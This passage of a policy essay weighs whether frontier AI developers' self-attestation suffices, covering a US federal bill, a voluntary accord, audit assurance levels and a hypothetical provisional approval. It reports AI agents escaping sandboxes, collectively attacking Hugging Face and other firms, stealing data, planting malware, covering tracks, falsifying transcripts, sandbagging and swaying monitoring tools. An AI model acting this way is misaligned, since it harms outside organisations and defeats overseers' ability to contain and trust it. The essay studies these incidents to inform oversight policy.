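These rules are sensible, but the developer would still choose and pay its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The bill would not assign auditors at random or limit how long a developer could keep the same one. Publishing the report with the lead auditor's signature is presumably meant to make auditors careful, and it may do so if someone can notice their mistakes.

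Very large developers would face a second, more ambitious check. They would have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were *adequate*, both for models on sale and for those used inside the company. This closes the gap in the Illinois audit, because a developer could no longer satisfy the verifier just by keeping modest promises. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

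Safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether the benefits outweigh that risk, and unlike ferry inspectors, they have no long accident record to consult.

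Several provisions would discourage verifiers from being lenient. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. Officials could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This is similar to the surprise re-checks in Gujarat, although the bill does not require any particular number of extra assessments.

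The bill would, however, make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the job without this protection, because one lawsuit could ruin them. But victims could not recover damages from a verifier that was merely negligent, which would risk only its licence.

#### How long statements would stand

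A company that already counted as large when the bill became law would have 12 months from that day to publish its framework and retain an auditor. An auditor hired on the day the framework is published would have no record of compliance to examine, so the audit would have to come later, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing the first one.

The stronger check, a report on whether safeguards were adequate, might first arrive 24 months after the bill became law, a year after the framework, even on the fastest official timetable. The government would have six months to write the licensing rules. If it licensed a verifier the day it finished them, very large developers would have another 12 months to retain one, and the first report could come six months after that. Any delay in licensing would also delay the later steps.

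The countdown to the deadline would start for every very large developer as soon as one verifier had capacity for one client. Several companies could then face the same deadline with only one firm to hire. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, since the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand.

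Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. The order would take effect when the developer received it, and the secretary would have to justify it in an expedited hearing. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability if the violation was wilful (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill would therefore let the government quickly stop a model it had never approved.

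#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A dispute has since arisen over its effect on state laws. The July version would stop states imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

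The difference could be large for audits. Under the July wording, a state might have been unable to require outside checks sooner than the federal timetable, and lawyers could have argued about whether Illinois's duty counted as "new". Under the outline, Illinois could keep its audit if it protected the public better than the federal one. Somebody would have to decide whether it did, and it isn't obvious how to compare a state audit, which checks compliance, with a federal assessment, which checks adequacy.

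Industry wants a single standard. At a panel in December, the head of the trade group CCIA said the aim was a consistent national approach and warned that conflicting rules burden smaller companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to hold back state rules for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under the July bill's fastest timetable, two of those three years could pass before the first licensed verifier reported.

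Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her new version of the bill would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so supporters will almost certainly have to introduce a new one.

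### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, after AI agents from two of the companies hacked into other organizations. Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its terms, as Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

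Under the accord, each company is expected to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for fixing what they find. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. A company could therefore meet its terms with either a month of adversarial testing or a consultant's review of its paperwork.

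The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later write into law. Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the meeting but did not sign.

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to go further. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside the developer, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The nearest precedent is the nuclear regulator's inspectors at the Vogtle site, but they worked for the government and had a licence to enforce. Invited evaluators depend on the developer for access, and the developer can end the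 arrangement.

An embedded evaluator would be most useful before a release, when US laws now in force require no outside check. The evaluator's usefulness depends on what they may see, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and who pays them. If the company can veto publication, outsiders learn only that an evaluator was present, which a developer with poor safeguards could arrange as easily as one with good safeguards.

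The companies also say they want different things from the law. By Fathom's account, Anthropic has argued that "self-assessment is not enough" and that the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model if outside assessors find an unacceptable risk. OpenAI has proposed that developers hire their own auditors and that the government only advise. Anthropic's proposal would come closest to verification before approval.

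California's SB 53 may give the voluntary promises a little legal force. If a frontier developer told the public that an outside auditor had checked its safeguards against catastrophic risk when none had, that would probably be a materially false statement about how it manages the risk. The attorney general could then seek a fine of up to $1 million, if an employee or the supposed auditor spoke up. A signatory does not break the law just by failing to hire the auditor it promised.

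## Whether self-attestation suits frontier AI developers

Most of the AI laws now in force let a developer sell a frontier model based on its own account of the risks. A regulator could defend this if AI met the conditions for provisional trust: the claim is testable, exposure is limited, a capable outsider checks it by a set date, the developer loses more by lying than it gains, and the regulator can withdraw approval quickly. Models that a developer runs on its own computers could meet several of these conditions, but models it gives away for others to run meet very few.

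### How specific the promises are

An inspector can test a developer's claim to follow its frontier AI framework only if the framework makes definite commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check the judgements.

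Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. To see what was feasible, the researchers also calculated the score for a company that matched the best commitments on every criterion, which was 54%.

| | Best commitments combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

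For a regulator, the companies' wording is more worrying than their total scores. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". An inspector can hardly show that a company failed to consider something. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

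The scores measure whether companies had made commitments in writing by late 2025, not how good those commitments were or what the companies did in practice. A careful company with a vague document would score badly, but an outsider who has only the document cannot distinguish that company from a careless one.

Developers could make claims that are easier to test. For example, a company could state that a particular version of its model, with the safety filters off, solved three of 40 tasks in a named hacking test. Another team could repeat that test but could not repeat a finding that the risk is "acceptable", so an approval that relies on a developer's word should be based on claims that can be tested this way.

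### Models that a developer can switch off

A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can choose its customers, filter their requests, watch for misuse and shut the model down. A developer can instead publish the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download a copy and remove its safeguards.

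*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for how developers could justify their decisions, treats hosting a model and publishing its weights as types of deployment, but for a regulator they are almost opposite cases. A government can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In the earlier comparison, most of the harm from published weights falls under K, the harm that continues after an operator stops. For a model that could do serious damage, only a check before publication would help. For a weak model, K is small, so the developer's word may be enough.

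Hosting does not make a release fully reversible, because someone may steal the weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen, and a thief could run stolen weights without the safeguards on the public service. A company's assurance that a hosted model is safe therefore depends partly on its security.

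AI models can also endanger outsiders before release. The American nuclear regulator does its main check before fuel is loaded because that is when the danger to the public begins. Most AI laws treat release as the equivalent point, but in July 2026 models harmed an outside company while their developer was still testing them.

### Agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own by using software tools. In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability. It intended to keep them in closed test environments, or sandboxes, fully isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in an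 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organization.

OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until it found evidence on 20 July. The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

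None of these accounts mentions a signed assurance to a regulator that the agents were isolated, so this was not a false declaration of the kind an Australian boat operator might make. But if a regulator had asked for such an assurance on 10 July, OpenAI could have signed it in good faith and been wrong. Its message to Hugging Face a week later suggests it had no idea the agents were not isolated.

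A penalty for carelessness, unlike one for lying, might have helped, since the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May and OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar discovery at Anthropic. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment internet access. The models stole data in one break-in and planted malware in another, and Anthropic did not notice at the time. Anthropic's framework had scored highest of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, so even comparatively good written commitments did not reveal the mistake.

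In May 2026 METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a sandbox or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Four developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models. Calculating a failure rate from the 44 incidents would require knowing how many tasks the agents had attempted.

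By September 2026, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* had concluded that no lab could guarantee that its agents would stay in their test environments with current systems. If so, no developer can honestly sign an unqualified statement that its agents are contained. A developer could instead state which barriers it has built, who last tried to break through them, and how quickly its staff would notice a breach.

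Within a few hours of the first message on the agents' message board, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. A regulator can reasonably measure the time to detection, T, in months for a ferry company with a bad safety manual, but T has to be hours or less for agents that act this quickly.

### The case for taking developers at their word

Developers know their models best, and they have the logs, computers and unreleased versions. Even Freedman and Hadfield, who campaign for independent verification, write that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. They add that groups such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the skill needed for an outside check.

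The developer's expertise was not enough in July, when Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity but OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Outsiders could not have managed alone either. METR's team relied on OpenAI's staff to answer questions and assemble data, and the team's understanding of the incident changed substantially over six days on site. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to involve it in the check, but does not make the check unnecessary.

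Another argument for self-attestation is that there is no agreed standard for what to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that without technical standards, assessors design their tests differently and outsiders struggle to compare the results. An official test might be a bad one, and developers could train their models to pass it. That is a reasonable objection to a rigid pass mark, but a developer writing its own assurance has no better standard to work from. If outsiders cannot yet establish that a model is safe, the developer's signature is not proof of safety either, and a regulator should ask for narrower claims and tighter limits on use.

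AI systems also change faster than auditors can assess them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would have about three new models to cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the company gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter.

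The developer's own statement goes out of date just as quickly, though, and much of what an auditor examines changes slowly. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, findings about logging and access controls more slowly, and findings about who may stop a release slowest. An outsider could check the parts that change slowly once or twice a year and leave automated monitoring to detect changes in the model.

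The best evidence for trusting developers is that some have reported against their own interest. Freedman and Hadfield argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept quiet in July, no independent institution would have discovered what happened. That is probably right about Anthropic but less certain for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might eventually have traced it.

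In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as an example of one held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

When a company refuses to declare one of its models safe, its later assurances become somewhat more informative, because the refusal shows that it does not approve every model. However, one refusal does not show how many unsafe models the company would approve, and it is not evidence about its competitors. It is also impossible to count the incidents that companies have not disclosed.

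### Why a developer's word can mislead

A developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI has made this argument itself, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI proposed that all developers be required to show that their safeguards work before building systems beyond agreed limits. Competition can also weaken the standard. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure risk relative to what competitors have done, so one company's lapse could be used to justify lapses by others.

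Developers do not always give in to commercial pressure. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The new security requirements caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But the pause followed a very public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do about a fault known only to its own staff.

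A developer can also tell the truth selectively. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*, OpenAI's report on the attack mentioned only "agents", while outside investigators put the number at about 700. OpenAI confirmed the figure when asked. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents.

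These gaps may have an innocent explanation. The two reports came out on the same day, and OpenAI may have left the details of the attack to the investigators. OpenAI's report also covered parts of the episode that theirs did not, including two incidents on 19 July in which agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure. Still, a regulator that received only OpenAI's report would have learned that an attack took place but not how large it was.

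A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this objection to self-attestation has no real parallel in shipping. A ferry's crew may work better when an inspector is aboard, but its pumps will not. An AI system might hide a dangerous ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A developer that based its assurance on those records could unknowingly pass on the model's deception.

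OpenAI has since recommended that developers make agents' records tamper-proof and track whether models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Both steps would help an honest developer. But test recognition also affects outside testers, perhaps more, because they know the model less well. This is a reason not to trust any single test, whoever runs it.

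### What an outsider can check

The METR investigation is the most detailed outside check of a failed safety measure at a frontier developer so far, and OpenAI decided much of what it could cover. The investigators could study the material only at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded most of the two-month run-up and the break-ins to its own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions.

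Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts", according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He thought the break-ins at OpenAI probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem.

METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. Refusing payment removes one of the incentives that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but the investigators still depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They acknowledge in a footnote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have to make that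 trade-off.

The investigators could not read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". METR's Hjalmar Wijk said the rogue agents' reasoning had often swayed the AI tools. An independent checker therefore also needs analytical tools that are independent of the developer.

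Outside assessments also have different purposes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an assessor may confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, look for weaknesses using the assessor's own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A biologist who designs a test for a company is supplying expertise, which is valuable but is not independent verification. A developer that announces "third-party assessment" without specifying its purpose may therefore be claiming very little. The forum says outside assessments complement internal safety work and do not replace it, and that few organizations can do them rigorously and securely.

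#### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust from the company.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
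| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Months at least | Faults in systems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
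| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus hardware inspections and several independent audit teams | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends that audits of frontier AI start at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), and that the most advanced developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also confirm that the company reported its own test results accurately and that the model on sale is the one it tested. The paper's estimates for the two highest levels assume that companies and governments will soon invest heavily in the methods.

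The recommended minimum, an AAL-1 audit, would probably have missed the failure in July. At that level the auditor examines one system and largely accepts the company's account of the rest, but the fault was in the environment where OpenAI ran its tests. An AAL-2 auditor also examines company practices, and might have found the fault if the sample had included the test environment.

Who pays the auditor remains a weak point. Brundage and colleagues don't require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit until AAL-3. At the two levels feasible now, they rely on safeguards such as disclosing financial ties and, at AAL-2, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors. The Gujarat trial is a reason to require independent payment sooner, since a central fund needs no new technology. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that carry out AI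 assessments, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

### Safety cases and internal audits

AI developers have begun to borrow the safety case from offshore oil and other hazardous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how the developer has to argue that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer might claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain the ability if it existed, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. After July, a developer that relies on containment needs more evidence than a description of the sandbox.

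On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

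The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI has proposed having several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, each of whom could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically.

The vetoes put a check before the risky activity, earlier than any of the AI laws require. But the people who hold them work for the company and presumably want it to succeed. In Britain, an offshore operator also writes its own safety case, but must then persuade a regulator that can refuse it. The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

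By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is further from the product team than a research manager is, but it is still part of the organization that made the model.

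Internal audit is another way to give reviewers inside a company some independence from the managers they review. Internal auditors examine how the company manages its risks and report directly to the board. Listed companies and banks have used them for decades, but seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors.

According to Gomez and colleagues, a developer could have auditors examine a model, the systems around it, or the way people decide to release it. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and delay releases most. Checks on monitoring and access controls rely more on ordinary security skills. An internal auditor assigned to make these checks might well have asked OpenAI's staff what would happen if an agent left its sandbox, and how they would know.

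Employees are less likely than contractors to leak secrets, but they are less independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives each only the information the task requires. They see no single right frequency for reviews, and would review fast-changing controls more often than slow-changing ones.

Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an internal audit is a first-party check, so a developer that relies on one is still vouching for itself. The audit is still useful to a regulator because it can correct honest mistakes before anyone signs and leaves records for an outsider to test. Outside auditors could spend less time working out how the company operates and more time repeating a sample of its work.

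### Whether penalties bite

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. Suppose another developer spends $100 million a year on computing to run its models and falsely claims to monitor them all. If it saves $20 million by lying and has a one-in-three chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $60 million to make lying unprofitable.

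California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove more than 60 violations for the total to exceed $60 million. In Europe, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $60 million only if a company takes in at least $2 billion a year, as the largest developers do. Loss of sales would be a stronger threat, but an American regulator has no licence to revoke. A $1 million fine is also about the price of one AAL-2 audit, so fear of a fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for the audit.

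### An illustration of provisional approval for one hosted model

No government offers the approval in this hypothetical example, and the numbers are only illustrative. A developer wants to start selling a hosted model on 1 March.

| Part of the approval | Terms |
|---|---|
| Signed statement | The model on sale is the version the company tested, and a digital fingerprint identifies it. With its filters off, it scored below stated limits in two named tests, one for hacking and one for help with biological weapons. The statement lists every run of those tests, every known incident in the past year and every safeguard the company has yet to finish. |
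| Short check before 1 March | An outside evaluator repeats part of both tests, tries to break out of the sandbox and watches staff shut the model down. |
| Limits on use | The developer keeps the weights private and sells only to 2,000 business customers whose identity it has confirmed. The model's agents cannot reach the open internet, or run for more than an hour without a person's approval. |
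| Full outside check | The regulator assigns an evaluator, pays from a central fund and requires a finished AAL-2 audit by 15 June. |
| Expiry | The approval lapses on 30 June unless the model has passed. Releasing an updated version does not move the date. |

As with interim ship certificates, a short check comes before the full audit, but this check is much stricter than a ship's because some possible failures would be irreversible. The full audit must be finished within three and a half months, which is tight for AAL-2 but makes it less likely that a successor will replace the model before the audit is complete.

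The developer must suspend the model at once if any of the following happens:

- An alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI already expects its own teams to pause the affected activity under a similar rule.
- The fingerprint of the model on sale no longer matches the one in the statement.
- The evaluator finds that the model exceeds either of the stated limits.
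- The company learns that someone may have copied the weights.
- The company refuses the evaluator access to agreed records for five working days.

The regulator can revoke the approval if the company knowingly left a failed test or an incident out of its statement. A company that lists an unfinished safeguard keeps its approval with tighter limits, which gives companies a reason to disclose problems.

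Suppose the evaluator repeats the hacking test on 20 April with a better method, and the model exceeds the limit. The developer suspends the model that day, after 50 days on sale. If this happened in 2027, the first audit under the Illinois law could be more than a year away.

Provisional approval would not protect against harm that takes only days. If a customer used the model on 3 March to make real progress on a weapon, the June audit would come too late. Until that audit, the regulator would rely on the short check, the filters and the choice of customers. If it doubted those, it should refuse provisional approval and wait for the full audit.

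It also would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were still being tested. To cover that period, the regulator would need similar terms for training and internal use, beginning with the sandbox. The 30-minute rule has a related weakness, because the 30 minutes start with an alert from the developer's own monitors. In July, the first alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on the 19th, eleven days after the agents began communicating.

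A model that hid its abilities could pass both checks. The AAL-2 auditor would look for signs of hidden abilities but could not rule them out, and might also miss deliberate deception by the company. If model weights were stolen, suspending the company's approval would not recover them.

The deadline may also be hard to meet, because few organizations can do the full audit and several developers might need one in the same spring. If the evaluator has not finished by 15 June, the regulator will have two weeks to decide whether to cut off 2,000 businesses or extend the approval without a completed audit.
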